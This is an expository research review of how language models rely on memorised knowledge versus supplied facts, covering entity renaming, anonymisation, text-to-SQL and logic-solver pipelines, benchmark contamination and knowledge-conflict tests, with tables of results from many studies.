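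A model that knows an ID may not use that knowledge in another task. The protoknowledge study comes closer to testing whether models do. It gave models a question and all the Wikidata IDs they needed to write a database query for it, with or without the IDs' labels. Without labels, the F1 score of the query results fell from 62.7 to 58.0 for GPT-4o and from 57.9 to 48.1 for Llama-3-70B.

The study interprets GPT-4o's small loss as a sign that it recognised the IDs. This is plausible, because in 41 of the 50 correct queries examined, GPT-4o also recognised the IDs when asked about them directly. But the prompt listed only the IDs that the query needed, with entities separate from relations, so a model can often put two or three items in the right places without recognising them. The study doesn't include a run with random numbers, which would have shown how often this happens.

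Both studies used models from 2023 and 2024. In both, the stronger OpenAI model recalled more IDs than the weaker one, so BRINK's result may not hold for models from late 2026.

### Recognising the dataset

A model can also work out what data it has been given without knowing any of the IDs. Kitson and Constantinou (2026), in *LLM-Augmented Causal Discovery*, asked language models which variables cause which in 26 published networks, and combined their answers with the results of statistical algorithms. To make the models less likely to recite the published links, they replaced the variable names with aliases. In Asia, a small network about lung disease, the variable "asia" became "endemic_travel".

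After a concern raised in peer review, Claude Opus 4.5 rated how easily someone could identify each network, from 0 (not identifiable) to 10 (identifiable with high confidence). Given only the aliases, it rated Alarm, Child, Hailfinder and Sachs 9, Insurance 8 and Asia 7. All six are well-known benchmarks. It recognised Alarm, a patient-monitoring network, partly because it had 37 variables, some of which formed groups of heart measurements. It also matched the aliases to the original names for the well-known networks.

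The aliases worked better on obscure networks. Mildew's rating fell from 7 with the original names to 2 with the aliases. However, Barley's rose from 4 to 8, which makes little sense, so these ratings are only rough judgements. Claude also had the information that the networks were benchmarks, which makes identification easier.

The aliases still had meaning, and Claude identified the networks from the number of variables and their subject matter, without seeing the links between them. Opaque IDs would hide the subject matter, but a knowledge graph contains other clues, especially if the renaming leaves dates unchanged. If a graph shows that person 412 was born on 4 August 1961 and was president, a model may well conclude that 412 is Barack Obama, and can then draw on everything it remembers about him. SynthWorlds therefore shifted the dates and deleted the pages whose subjects a model could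 guess.

A model may recognise a dataset without reciting it. Kitson and Constantinou found only a weak, statistically insignificant correlation between the ratings and how much the combined answers improved on the better of the two sources alone. The language models' accuracy on their own is a more direct check. Their average F1 was 0.61 on the six well-known networks and 0.56 on the other twenty. On Sachs, which Claude rated 9, they scored just 0.40, whereas a model reciting the published links would score close to 1. The models that answered were smaller than the model that rated the networks, so they may not have recognised the networks at all.

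### New numbers for old numbers

The cleanest way to test whether changing IDs matters in itself is to use data that never had names. In *Lost in Serialization*, Herbst, Karbevska and colleagues (2026) took 49 kinds of graph problem, with 100 graphs each, in which the nodes already had numbers. They randomly renumbered every graph ten times and re-sorted the list of links each time. The pattern of links stayed the same, and there were no facts about particular node numbers for a model to recall.

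The models' answers changed with the numbering, even on problems with a numerical answer, which should have stayed the same. Temperature was zero, so random sampling wasn't the cause. Answers generally varied more when the model was worse at the task, and less in larger models. This is what one would expect if a model that can't solve a problem makes a guess that depends on small details of the input. A change in an individual answer after renaming is therefore weak evidence that the model had been using memory.

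Numbers can also hint at the answer. In one of the problems, a graph's nodes form two groups, with links only between the groups, and the task is to find the largest possible set of pairs. In the original data, the first group always had the lowest numbers, such as 1 to 6, and the second group had the rest. G1, a model trained on problems from this collection, had apparently learned to rely on that pattern, and its accuracy dropped when the numbers were random. Numbering people in family-tree order, with parents before children, would create the same kind of hint. BRINK avoids this by assigning numbers at random.

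Renaming can also change the order of the input, for example when a program lists triples alphabetically. Herbst and colleagues found that shuffling a list of links lowered accuracy, most of all for the models trained on graph problems. An experimenter who lets the order change is therefore testing the effects of the new names and the new order together.

### A loss with nothing to recall

In *GRAIN*, Yuan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared kinds of names on the shortest-path problem, where a model has to find the shortest route between two points from a list of distances. The points had consecutive numbers, random numbers such as 8392, or meaningful names such as Knights Market and Xundral View. A program generated the graphs and distances, so no model could have memorised the answer. Each problem came in a plain version and as a realistic story, such as walking to a hospital. The table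 gives the percentage of correct answers for five of the eight models and the average for all eight.

| Model | Plain, consecutive | Plain, random | Plain, names | Story, consecutive | Story, random | Story, names |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 83.3 | 66.7 | 75.0 | 71.7 | 76.7 | 68.3 |
| DeepSeek 3.2 (reasoning) | 96.6 | 91.5 | 93.2 | 86.4 | 94.9 | 91.5 |
| Qwen-plus | 80.4 | 82.0 | 82.4 | 72.6 | 76.5 | 84.3 |
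| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 23.3 | 13.3 | 51.7 | 56.7 | 68.3 | 65.0 |
| Qwen3-4B | 60.0 | 40.0 | 51.7 | 53.3 | 43.3 | 46.7 |
| Average of eight | 56.6 | 46.5 | 57.8 | 52.7 | 53.4 | 54.3 |

On the plain version, all eight models did better with meaningful names than with random numbers, by 11 points on average. In an ordinary renaming test, this gap would look like evidence of memorisation. It is also larger than the 4.8 to 7.8 points that models lost in HiddenPathQA when they had the right path, so difficulty with the IDs themselves might explain all of that loss. But the tasks are quite different, and a shortest-path problem requires a model to track many more IDs.

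On the story version, the models scored only about 1 point higher on average with names than with random numbers, and four of the eight did better with random numbers. This may be because a story puts a noun next to the ID, as in "Server 8392", so the model can't confuse the ID with a distance.

The results for single models are uncertain because the percentages imply only about 43 to 60 questions for each. For a score near 70%, sampling error is about 12 points either way, so GPT-5-nano's improvement from 71.7% to 76.7% with random numbers in stories could easily be chance. The 11-point average on the plain version is more reliable because the difference was in the same direction for every model, although the average falls to 7.5 points without Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite.

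Training can remove most of this sensitivity. Yuan and colleagues trained a small model to extract the graph from the text and pass it to a program that solves the problem. When the training data included all the kinds of names, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of about 0.7 points across them. Without this variety, the standard deviation was about 5.8 points and overall accuracy fell from 96.8% to 79.2%.

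### Why random IDs are harder to handle

Models read text as tokens. A common name may be a single token, but a random number or string usually splits into several tokens that are unrelated in ordinary text. The model has to keep these tokens together and in order whenever it refers to the entity. Different models split IDs differently, so the same set of IDs can be easier for one model than for another.

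Random IDs are also easy to confuse. In the Gene Ontology, GO:0060219, for the development of light-sensitive cells in the eye, differs by one digit from GO:0060519, for a process in the growth of the prostate. If a model mixed up the two names, the resulting sentence would be obviously strange and the model might correct it, but a sentence with the wrong ID would not look wrong.

Small copying errors add up over a long answer. If a model copies each ID correctly 99.5% of the time, it will copy 40 of them without a mistake in 82% of cases (0.995^40). In the *GRAIN* results, for example, one version of the trained model scored about 95% on individual links when it wrote out a graph, but got the whole graph exactly right only 63% of the time. That result does not separate the kinds of names.

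An opaque ID also hides the type of thing it stands for, unless the data include the type separately. None of these experiments measures how much each of the four difficulties contributes.

### An uneven cost across ordinary benchmarks

*On the Impact of Anonymization on the Performance of Large Language Models* indicates how much the performance lost by replacing names depends on the task. It tested five models from 2024 on 6,210 questions from eleven benchmarks. An automatic tool replaced names and other identifying details with numbered tags that show the type of detail, so London might become "LOC-1" throughout a text. The tool put the original names back into the answers before they were scored. The table shows the change in score, in points, for three of the models.

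| Benchmark | Content | GPT-4o mini | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-72B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RGB | Questions with retrieved documents | −48 | −35 | −44 |
| MMLU-Pro | Academic and professional knowledge | −8 | −5 | −10 |
| MedQA | Medical questions | −5 | −3 | −4 |
| ARC | School science | +2 | −5 | −4 |
| MuSR | Multi-step reasoning | 0 | −1 | −2 |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | −1 | +8 | +5 |

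The number of names in the text doesn't explain the pattern. RGB averages 79 name mentions per question and MuSR 67, yet performance collapsed on RGB and barely changed on MuSR. Losing access to memorised facts is also a poor explanation for the RGB result, because the benchmark supplies documents to answer from. In SynthWorlds, models with supplied documents did slightly better on invented names than on real ones.

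Details the tool missed are a more likely cause. It finds about 91% of the details it should replace, so it would miss about seven in a text with 79 mentions. The same person could then appear under a name in one sentence and a tag in the next, which breaks the requirement that a renaming be consistent. The study does not test this explanation.

Some replacements removed information needed to answer the question. One question gives yesterday's and today's exchange rates for the euro, $1.36 and $1.40, and asks what has happened. After the tool replaced both amounts with tags, nobody could have known which was higher, and the model wrongly concluded that the euro had fallen. In a question about solar eclipses, the Earth and the Sun became two numbered locations, which made two of the answers look alike, and the model chose the wrong one. Neither mistake is evidence of poor reasoning or of a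 memorised answer.

A higher score can be just as misleading. In one medical question, the tool replaced three of the four options with tags, and the model chose the only one left in words. The paper counts this as correct, although it prints a different option as the reference answer. It also suggests that familiar names lead models to false associations on TruthfulQA and that removing them helps. It states that all five models held steady or improved, but its table shows a one-point drop for GPT-4o mini.

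The study also concludes that stronger models depend more on names, since Qwen2.5-72B lost 6.9 points on average and the much weaker Teuken-7B lost only 2.3. This doesn't follow, because Teuken-7B's scores had less room to fall. They were at or near zero on two of the benchmarks even with the original names.

### Choosing a replacement

The same study compared ways of replacing names, using GPT-4o mini on three benchmarks. Random strings did about as well as typed tags or slightly worse, so showing the type helped little on those questions. Keeping different names for different things mattered much more. On MuSR, the model scored 0.70 with numbered tags, 0.58 when every city became "[CITY]", and 0.52 when the same blank marker replaced everything. Telling the model that the text was anonymised made no consistent difference.

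None of these studies tests swapped real names, where Toronto becomes Lyon throughout the data. Such names are easy to read and copy, but they prompt the model to recall facts about the wrong city. In the RDFS experiment, terms in the wrong places hurt performance more than random strings did, so a swap may lower the score for that reason alone. An invented name like Metrovale avoids this problem and is probably the best choice for testing recall of particular entities, provided it doesn't suggest anything false about them. Random IDs are better for testing whether a model can work without any clues from names, but some of the drop in score may then come from difficulty handling the IDs.

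| Replacement for "Toronto" | Removes | Keeps | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Official ID | The readable name | A link to stored facts, if the model knows the ID | Recall remains possible for well-known entities |
| Random number, such as 8392 | Stored facts, type and other hints in the name | Which mentions refer to the same thing | Confusion with quantities or similar IDs |
| Random string, such as k7Qx2b | Stored facts, type and other hints in the name | Which mentions refer to the same thing | Many tokens per ID and more copying errors |
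| Numbered tag with a type, such as City-17 | Stored facts and most hints in the name | Type, and which mentions refer to the same thing | The type may narrow down the answer |
| Invented name of the right type, such as Metrovale | Stored facts about the real city | Type, ease of reading and resemblance between related names | The name may suggest something false |
| Swapped real name, such as Lyon | The link to the right stored facts | Type and ease of reading | Stored facts about the other city contradict the data |

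## Does it help to let the model write a query or a program?

Random IDs are hard for a model to copy and keep apart, and familiar names can steer it towards recalled answers. A program has neither problem, so many systems have the model translate the question into a formal query, which a database or logic solver executes. With this approach, renaming entities or altering facts affects accuracy much less, but accuracy isn't always higher. The model may still rely on names or memorised queries when it writes the query.

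### One question, three ways

In the family graph without its brotherOf triple, a model that answers "Who is 139's brother?" directly reads the triples as text and replies "205". The reply doesn't show how the model reached that answer.

SQL is the standard query language for databases. Suppose the database has one table of fathers and their children and another of uncles and their nephews or nieces. The model sees only the schema, which lists the tables and columns without their contents, and writes:

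```
SELECT uncle_of.uncle
FROM father_of JOIN uncle_of ON father_of.child = uncle_of.child
WHERE father_of.father = 139;
```

The database looks up 139's children, matches them with the rows of the other table, and returns 205.

For a logic program, here in the language Prolog, the model writes out the facts and a rule. The sign ":-" means "if".

```
father_of(139, 14).
uncle_of(205, 14).
brother_of(X, Y) :- father_of(X, Z), uncle_of(Y, Z).
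?- brother_of(139, Y).
```

Prolog searches for values that satisfy the rule and finds Z = 14 and Y = 205.

Recall can still affect what the model writes:

- **Tables and columns:** the model chooses uncle_of because it knows what an uncle is. It could not do so if the table were called r7.
- **Identifiers:** if the question names Justin Bieber and the database uses Wikidata's Q-numbers, the model may supply the number from memory.
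- **Query pattern:** the model may have seen the same question in training, along with its published query.
- **The answer:** nothing prevents a model from writing "Jaxon Bieber" into the query as a constant.

If a query only tests whether values are equal, its execution is always invariant under renaming, as long as any names in the query are changed too. The risk then lies in writing the query, because the whole system is invariant only if the model, given the renamed question and schema, writes an equivalent query with the new names.

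Letting the model write a query or a program may not help. *The Case for Text-to-SQL Friendly Logical Database Design* (2026) gives an example in which the correct query counts molecules whose "carcinogenic_flag" is "+". When that column was named "label", the generated query counted the molecules marked "−" instead. A database runs such a query without reporting an error. *Same Data, Different Schemas* (2026) found that models' queries and final answers also differed substantially between logically equivalent schemas that held the same data.

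### Questions about altered tables

*LLM-Symbolic Integration for Robust Temporal Tabular Reasoning* (Kulkarni, Dixit and colleagues, 2025) compared direct answers with SQL queries on TempTabQA-C, a set of questions about athletes and their medals. Some questions use real facts from Wikipedia and others use altered ones. The model received the full data when answering directly but only the schema when writing SQL. The table gives the percentage of exactly correct answers for two models from 2024.

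| Method | GPT-4o, real | GPT-4o, altered | Gap | Gemini 1.5 Pro, real | Gemini 1.5 Pro, altered | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 56.6 | 42.4 | 14.2 | 52.9 | 39.9 | 13.0 |
| Direct, step by step | 69.9 | 48.5 | 21.4 | 66.5 | 55.8 | 10.7 |
| Python program, table visible | 56.4 | 47.1 | 9.3 | 53.8 | 46.2 | 7.6 |
| SQL, fixed examples | 65.2 | 60.9 | 4.3 | 59.1 | 55.5 | 3.6 |
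| SQL, examples chosen for each question | 71.6 | 68.7 | 3.0 | 65.3 | 65.1 | 0.2 |

The real set has 578 questions and the altered set has 699, so they aren't fully matched, and gaps of up to about 5 points could be due to chance. The SQL gaps are all smaller than that, which is good evidence that the SQL systems' answers depend on the data in the database and not on facts the model memorised about the athletes.

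The Python results suggest why. The model also wrote a program there, but it first copied the values it needed from the table into variables, and the gap was 7.6 to 9.3 points. Letting a program do the calculation is apparently not enough if the model still supplies the data.

On the real facts, the best SQL method was about as accurate as step-by-step answers. SQL also held up better on long tables. GPT-4o's step-by-step accuracy fell from 74.2% on small tables to 56.1% on large ones, while its accuracy using SQL with chosen examples fell only from 73.9% to 72.9%. Kulkarni and colleagues partly attribute the drop in direct-answer accuracy on large tables to reliance on memory, but long tables are harder to read whatever the model remembers. The error in their example looks more like miscounting than recall. A model working step by step said that Áron Szilágyi won the most gold medals in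 2020, although the table lists one gold for that year and two for 2022.

Newer models still have trouble with altered tables when they answer directly. In *The Table Says Otherwise*, Wang and Liu (2026) changed facts in a football database, such as players' citizenship and clubs' stadiums, and asked 214 questions about both versions without requesting step-by-step reasoning. On the altered version, GPT-5.4-Mini lost no accuracy on single-table lookups, 10.1 points on questions that required connecting tables, and 18.9 points (14 of 74 questions) on those that also required comparing, counting or ordering records. Gemini-3.1-Flash-Lite lost only 5.4 points on this last group. Wang and Liu read some of the models' explanations and found that many cited real-world facts, but they have not yet counted how many wrong answers match the original database. They also plan a comparison with SQL.

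### Tables that models know by heart

A model that sees a well-known table may recognise it and recall whole rows. *Elephants Never Forget* (Bordt, Nori and colleagues, 2024) introduced four tests for such recall. The model must continue a file from its opening rows, continue it from a random position, fill in a highly distinctive value missing from a row, or give only the first token of the next row.

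Bordt and colleagues found that GPT-4 could reproduce all of Iris and Wine, two classic practice datasets. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 could continue the opening rows of Adult, a popular census dataset, but not random ones. The researchers found no sign that either model had memorised datasets that were not freely available online before 2022. They then changed some digits and the format of the data in prediction tasks. Accuracy fell by an average of 6 points on the memorised datasets and not at all on the new ones, so the changes had not made the task itself harder. This supports the narrow claim that memorised rows had inflated the scores on those datasets.

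Verbatim tests can miss weaker traces of training. *When Large Language Models Know the Table* (Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues, 2025) ran all four tests on open models, which failed every item for the Adult dataset. It then used multiple-choice questions, in which a model had to pick a row's missing values or find the one genuine row among five. By Silvestri and colleagues' criterion, four of eight well-known datasets were contaminated. This criterion is lenient, because a model only has to beat random guessing on the real table, and general knowledge of how age relates to income might be enough for that. They treat this as the weakest level of evidence and also compare models with guesses based on how common each value is. Few other studies check for contamination. *The Illusion of Generalization in Tabular Language Models* (2026) reviewed five papers on language models for tables and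 found no contamination analysis in any.

A model can also depend on familiar names without having memorised the table. In *Cleaning or Recalling?*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested current models on data cleaning, which means finding and correcting wrong values. In one benchmark, some films wrongly have a range of years instead of a single year. DeepSeek-V4-Pro corrected 91% of these cells when the film titles were real and 18% when they were invented, although the ranges were the same. Choosing the middle year would have been right for 167 of the 190 films, but the prompt didn't explain this convention, so the model probably recalled the release dates of the real films. A separate test found no sign that the models had memorised the benchmark's rows.

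TabClean, a system in which a language model writes a cleaning program, kept high scores after renaming on two other benchmarks, about hospitals and beers. This fits the idea that programs rely less on names, but the comparison with direct editing isn't fair. TabClean had the whole table, including repeated records from which it could copy a correct value, while the models that edited cells directly mostly received 20 rows at a time, each about a different entity.

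### Graph tools and hidden table names

*DW-Bench* (Ahmed and Sakar, 2026) contains 1,046 questions about how the tables in company-style databases are connected. Some connections are foreign keys, where a column in one table refers to rows in another. Others are lineage links, which record that one table was built from another. The models received all or part of the schema as text, or used nine ready-made functions, such as one that finds the shortest path between two tables. In a further condition, they wrote and ran their own code.

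Ahmed and Sakar then replaced the table names with labels such as Table_A in four of the five schemas. The figures show the percentage of exactly correct answers with the real names, followed by the change in percentage points with the labels.

| Method | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Change | DeepSeek-V3 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole schema as text | 71.8 | −15.0 | 68.4 | −27.9 |
| Parts found by text similarity | 69.3 | −25.8 | 74.5 | −31.9 |
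| Tables near those in the question | 71.2 | −27.7 | 82.3 | −24.6 |
| Graph functions | 91.2 | −3.4 | 91.4 | −4.2 |
| Own code | 87.1 | −7.6 | 83.4 | +0.6 |

Qwen2.5-72B lost 3.7 points with the graph functions. Across all three models, the methods that only supplied text lost 9 to 32 points. Table names such as DimCustomer and FactInternetSales hint at which tables belong together, and some of these schemas are public, so the models may have memorised them. Meaningless labels may also be harder to track. The experiment doesn't separate these causes. It also left the column names unchanged, so some hints remained.

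The small losses with graph functions suggest that the whole system's answers depend little on table names. They are weaker evidence about the model itself, because it only has to choose a function and copy the table's label into it. Ahmed and Sakar acknowledge that near-perfect scores on easy questions are "by design".

The hard questions are more informative about the model. Even with the functions, the three models answered only 57–60% of them correctly. They averaged about 12% on one type, which asks which tables a change would affect. Answering these questions requires following all the lineage links from the changed table and then the foreign keys from every table reached. Ahmed and Sakar conclude that the models cannot plan this combination of steps. The limit of three function calls may have contributed, but Gemini got none of these questions right even with five rounds of its own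 code. The wording may also have contributed, because the example in the paper doesn't say that foreign keys count in both directions. Models reached 98–100% when the prompt contained the computed result, but that shows only that they could report it.

### Passing the logic to a solver

LINC, a 2023 system, has a language model translate premises and a conclusion into formal logic. A theorem prover then determines whether the conclusion is true, false or uncertain. In *Robustness of Neurosymbolic Reasoners on First-Order Logic Problems*, Bansal, Kurniawan and Frermann (2025) tested LINC on 81 problems and on versions that replaced the original nouns with implausible ones but kept the logic the same. The table shows the percentage of correct answers for LINC and for the same models reasoning step by step.

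| Model | Step by step, original | Step by step, swapped | LINC, original | LINC, swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 0.3 7B | 87.7 | 61.7 | 60.5 | 56.8 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 87.7 | 86.4 | 66.7 | 66.7 |
| Qwen2.5 32B | 88.9 | 90.1 | 70.4 | 74.1 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 92.6 | 90.1 | 69.1 | 66.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 92.6 | 72.8 | 60.5 | 55.6 |

LINC's accuracy never fell by more than 5 points, and none of its changes were statistically significant. But it was less accurate than step-by-step reasoning in every row, even with the swapped nouns, and three of the five models were stable without LINC. The result supports the claim that a solver makes answers more robust to new words, but not that it makes them more accurate.

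LINC's errors came largely from the translation. A model might write "Dog" in one premise and "CuteDog" in another without stating that a cute dog is a dog. The prover then returns "uncertain" for a conclusion that does follow. Models also wrote Likes(x, y) in one place and Likes(x) in another, which the prover rejects.

Stronger models make fewer of these mistakes, but they also need the solver less. *Empirical Analysis of Chain-of-Thought and Solver-Augmented Large Language Models* (Wang, Seggoju and Paschke, 2026) tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Claude Sonnet 4 and DeepSeek's reasoning model on three standard benchmarks. Adding a solver changed average accuracy by less than 1 percentage point for each model, because they already scored above 96% without one.

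The solver helped with longer deductions. On artificial problems, it did about as well as step-by-step reasoning up to 5 steps, but was 14 points ahead at 14–17 steps. At that length, it kept 76.7% of the accuracy it had on the shortest problems, compared with 62.2% for step-by-step reasoning. Wang and colleagues had discarded problems on which a language model's direct answer disagreed with the solver's. That should have favoured step-by-step reasoning, which makes the solver's advantage more convincing.

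### Memorised queries

Gashkov, Perevalov and colleagues (2025), in *SPARQL Query Generation with LLMs*, looked for memorisation in how models translate questions into SPARQL, the usual query language for public knowledge graphs. They gave eleven open models questions such as "Who developed Skype?" along with the IDs needed for the query. One version used Wikidata's own IDs, and the other used random numbers with a made-up prefix and a prompt that didn't mention Wikidata. Both versions stated which ID meant "Skype" and which meant "developer", so the models didn't need to recall either.

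On QALD-9-plus, a popular benchmark, the random IDs lowered the share of correct queries from 61% to 46% for Mistral-Large, from 56% to 50% for Qwen 2.5 72B, and from 40% to 35% for Llama 3.3 70B. On the rarely used MCWQ, the best model got 15% right with Wikidata's IDs, and no model wrote more than two correct queries out of 155 with random ones. Gashkov and colleagues attribute the contrast between the benchmarks to memorisation of the popular one. They first suspected that MCWQ's awkward wording was the problem, but scores barely changed when they rewrote 140 of its questions. The contrast is still weak evidence of memorisation, because MCWQ questions often combine several conditions, and rewording them doesn't make the queries simpler.

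Some of the queries offer more direct evidence, because they contained genuine Wikidata IDs even though the prompt had supplied only made-up ones. The genuine IDs must have come from training. It's unclear how often this happened, because the paper's error rates appear to pool all the prompts, including those where Wikidata IDs were expected. The protoknowledge study likewise found that models have memorised many common Q-numbers, but memorising an ID doesn't mean that a model has memorised the test question.

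Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, reworded SQL questions to test whether models had memorised them. They had GPT-5 write ten versions of each question and ranked these by how much their sentence structure differed from the original. On Spider, a benchmark from 2018, all six models lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the most distant versions. On BIRD, from 2023, accuracy hardly changed. Memorisation of Spider's published wording would produce this pattern, but the two benchmarks differ in more than age. Some rewordings also changed the question's meaning, but in a check of 100 Spider questions, this was no more common in distant versions than in close ones.

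An earlier study, *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024), compared Spider with Termite, a new dataset built so that no model would have seen it. According to Safarzadeh and colleagues, GPT-3.5 did much worse on Termite. Together, these studies make it likely that scores on old public benchmarks overstate how well models write queries for a private database, though the database would still execute those queries correctly.

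### Does the system reason, or the model?

Bansal et al. and Wang et al. both describe the model in a solver system as a semantic parser, which translates ordinary language into a formal one. On this view, the system reasons symbolically because the solver does, but the model itself may not reason at all. Wang et al. found that open models with 14 to 32 billion parameters nearly matched GPT-5 when a solver did the deduction, which fits the view that translation is easier than reasoning.

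But the model can end up doing most of the inference while translating the question. In the SQL version of the family question, it had to work out that an uncle of 139's child may be 139's brother and build the query around that connection, so the database only had to match rows. When the question states every rule, as in LINC's problems, the model can translate one sentence at a time and leave the solver to find the chain of deductions. This probably explains why solvers help most with long deductions, and why models that had a function for each step still failed the hardest DW-Bench questions, where they had to combine the steps themselves.

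Crediting the model with symbolic inference would require showing that its queries stay equivalent when all the names change, and none of these experiments shows that. Kulkarni and colleagues altered facts but kept the schema, Ahmed and Sakar renamed tables but not columns, and Gashkov and colleagues changed the IDs but told the models what each one meant. Their results mostly concern whole systems, which is what matters to a hospital that wants correct answers from its own records.

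Such a user can also read the query before trusting its result, which a direct answer doesn't allow. If the model has written a remembered name or an outdated ID into the query, someone who knows the database can see the constant and remove it. A wrong choice between two plausible columns is much harder to spot.

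## How can one show that a model used the supplied facts?

When a model answers directly, there is no query to inspect, so evidence that it used the supplied facts has to come from experiments. Renaming shows how much worse a model does without familiar names. Other tests keep the names but change or remove the facts, or check which facts a system retrieved. These tests show that current models often follow the supplied facts, even false ones. It is much harder to show that a model reasoned over the facts instead of copying one of them.

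### False facts about real things

*Don't Pick a Winner* (Pham Van and Tran, 2026) introduces GRACE, a benchmark that keeps each question fixed and changes only the supplied facts. The questions come from LC-QuAD 2.0, a set of questions about Wikidata. Each question has four versions of its facts: one correct, one missing a fact on the path to the answer, one with a wrong entity in place of the answer, and one with both the right and the wrong facts. The model's closed-book answer is the same in all four, so any difference in its replies comes from the supplied facts.

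The most informative cases are questions that a model answers correctly without any data. If it then receives a false fact and repeats it, recall can't explain the reply. When models received the wrong entity on such questions and were free to use their own knowledge, Qwen3.5-35B-A3B answered correctly only 8.2% of the time and Llama-3.1-8B 12.0%. A system that had the models write down what they knew before answering raised these figures to 67.0% and 32.2%, so they had not lost the knowledge altogether.

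But many of the other replies did not repeat the false fact. Llama gave a wrong answer in only 19.9% of cases, so it declined to answer in about 68%. Llama could answer the same questions without the false fact, so the fact clearly affected the replies in which it declined, but Llama did not follow the fact in those replies.

The rate also depends on how the system picks its words. Two methods, CAD and AdaCAD, compare the model's predictions with and without the supplied facts, then strengthen the facts' effect. With these methods, Llama's share of wrong answers rose to 47.9% and 69.7%. The model and the facts were the same, so a high rate of following false facts does not measure how well a model reasons.

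Models may rely more on triples than on ordinary text. In *Exploring Knowledge Conflicts for Faithful LLM Reasoning*, Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2026) gave 12 models triples and passages that disagreed, with prompts that warned of possible conflicts. On 802 one-step questions, false triples with correct passages lowered GPT-5.1's F1 from 90.2 to 46.7, while false passages with correct triples lowered it only to 68.5. Asking for step-by-step reasoning helped 11 of the 12 models when the triples were false.

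In one of the paper's examples, GPT-4o's reply included both the right city and the wrong one. Such a reply has an F1 of 0.67, even though it doesn't favour either source. An F1 of 46.7 therefore doesn't mean that the model followed the false triples half the time.

### Following a fact or copying it

In both benchmarks, the false triple contains the false answer, so a model can find the triple whose relation resembles the question and copy the entity at the other end. This uses the data and is enough for a simple lookup, but it isn't inference. The altered football tables are a harder test in this respect because a model may need to join a changed fact with others.

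A test of inference should change a fact that leads to the answer without stating it. *SYNTHWORLDS* included the question of who gave their name to the city where Ryan Reynolds was born. Suppose a model receives the false fact that he was born in Sydney. Its answer would then indicate what it did:

- **George Vancouver:** it ignored the false fact and gave the real-world answer.
- **Sydney:** it copied the false fact without finishing the question.
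- **Lord Sydney:** it combined the false fact with its own knowledge of how Sydney got its name.

*Can LLMs Reconcile Knowledge Conflicts in Counterfactual Reasoning* (2025) uses this kind of test. The model has to override memorised facts about some entities while still recalling facts about others. Some of the false premises are irrelevant to the question, so they should not change the answer. For a question over a graph, an experimenter could also supply altered versions of the facts the model would otherwise recall, so that no step depends on memory.

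Models that usually follow the supplied evidence on simple questions may do so less often on questions that take several steps. *When Abundance Conceals Weakness* (2026), which used text instead of triples, found that on PopQA, a set of simple questions about entities, models followed contradictory evidence in 81.0% of cases and kept their own answer in 13.4%. On StrategyQA, where questions take several steps, they kept their own answer in 28.4% of cases. The number of steps may not be the only reason for the difference, since StrategyQA asks yes-or-no questions.

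### Supplying another question's facts

In *The Answer Path and the Grounding Instruction in LLM Question Answering*, Canedo (2026) replaced all the facts at once. The study tested six models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, on 125 Wikidata questions, each with up to 50 triples. In the "wrong" condition, the triples came from a different question and were usually unrelated to the one being asked.

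Canedo also varied the instruction, using a strict prompt to "answer using only the provided facts" and a permissive one that let the models add their own knowledge. The table gives the F1 scores.

| Facts supplied | Strict prompt | Permissive prompt |
|---|---|---|
| The question's own | 0.579 | 0.627 |
| Another question's | 0.005 | 0.231 |
| None | 0.035 | not run |

The scores can be compared within a column but not between columns, because the strict prompt required a fixed answer format, the permissive one didn't, and the scoring program read the two kinds of reply differently. With the right facts supplied, which prompt scored higher depended on how the replies were read.

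In another experiment, Canedo kept the triples on the path to the answer and replaced all the others with unrelated ones. With the strict prompt and four of the models, F1 changed by 0.003. Replacing the path as well brought F1 close to zero. The models' answers therefore depended on the relevant facts, not on having some facts or a familiar setting.

This is good evidence that the model's answers depend on the supplied facts, but it doesn't show where the answers came from. A model could recall an answer and give it only when the supplied facts seemed to support it. It would do well with the right facts and decline to answer with the wrong ones, just like a model that took its answers from the facts. Supplying a false fact can distinguish the two models, because it supports an answer that the first would not have recalled.

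With the permissive prompt, models often gave right answers that the supplied facts did not support. When the triples belonged to another question, F1 averaged 0.231, with 0.551 on questions the model could already answer without a graph and 0.006 on those it couldn't. Nearly all of that average therefore came from recall.

It is less clear whether irrelevant facts make models recall less. With no facts and a third prompt, which asked for the best answer from the model's own knowledge, average F1 was 0.299, or 0.068 higher than with irrelevant facts. But GPT-5 scored higher with irrelevant facts (0.387) than without facts (0.334), while Claude Haiku 4.5 scored only 0.027 with irrelevant facts. The change of prompt could explain some or all of the average difference.

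A mismatch of this kind had already misled Canedo. An early comparison used a strict prompt with the graph's facts and an unrestricted prompt without them, and the graph seemed to lower F1 by 0.338 on four-hop questions. When both conditions used the strict prompt, the graph raised F1 by 0.147, but the gain was not statistically significant, as there were only 12 four-hop questions.

### Replacing only the relation

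A model may notice which entities the data mention and ignore how the data connect them. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, reported that models in graph-based conversation often rely on their own knowledge even when they receive exactly the right part of the graph. Okonkwo and Arpinar (2026) looked at the relations specifically in *Do LLMs actually use relations in a KG?*

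In one study, six models from 2024 were asked to continue a conversation using a fact from a graph. One version gave the correct fact, such as (Iron Man, starred_actors, Robert Downey Jr.). Another replaced the relation with a wrong one, such as written_by. A third listed only the two entities. The conversations came from OpenDialKG, with 3,216 turns and 175 relations, and from a new dataset, WoW-KG, with 778 turns and 219 relations.

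To measure how much a reply changed, they subtracted its ROUGE-L score from 1. ROUGE-L measures how much of the wording two texts share in the same order. They then computed

ratio = (change after replacing the relation) / (change after removing it)

The ratio was between 0.82 and 0.98 for every model on both graphs. Okonkwo and Arpinar interpret this as evidence that models mostly use the entities and rarely use the relation. They argue that if a model used relations, replacing a relation would disrupt its reply much less than removing it.

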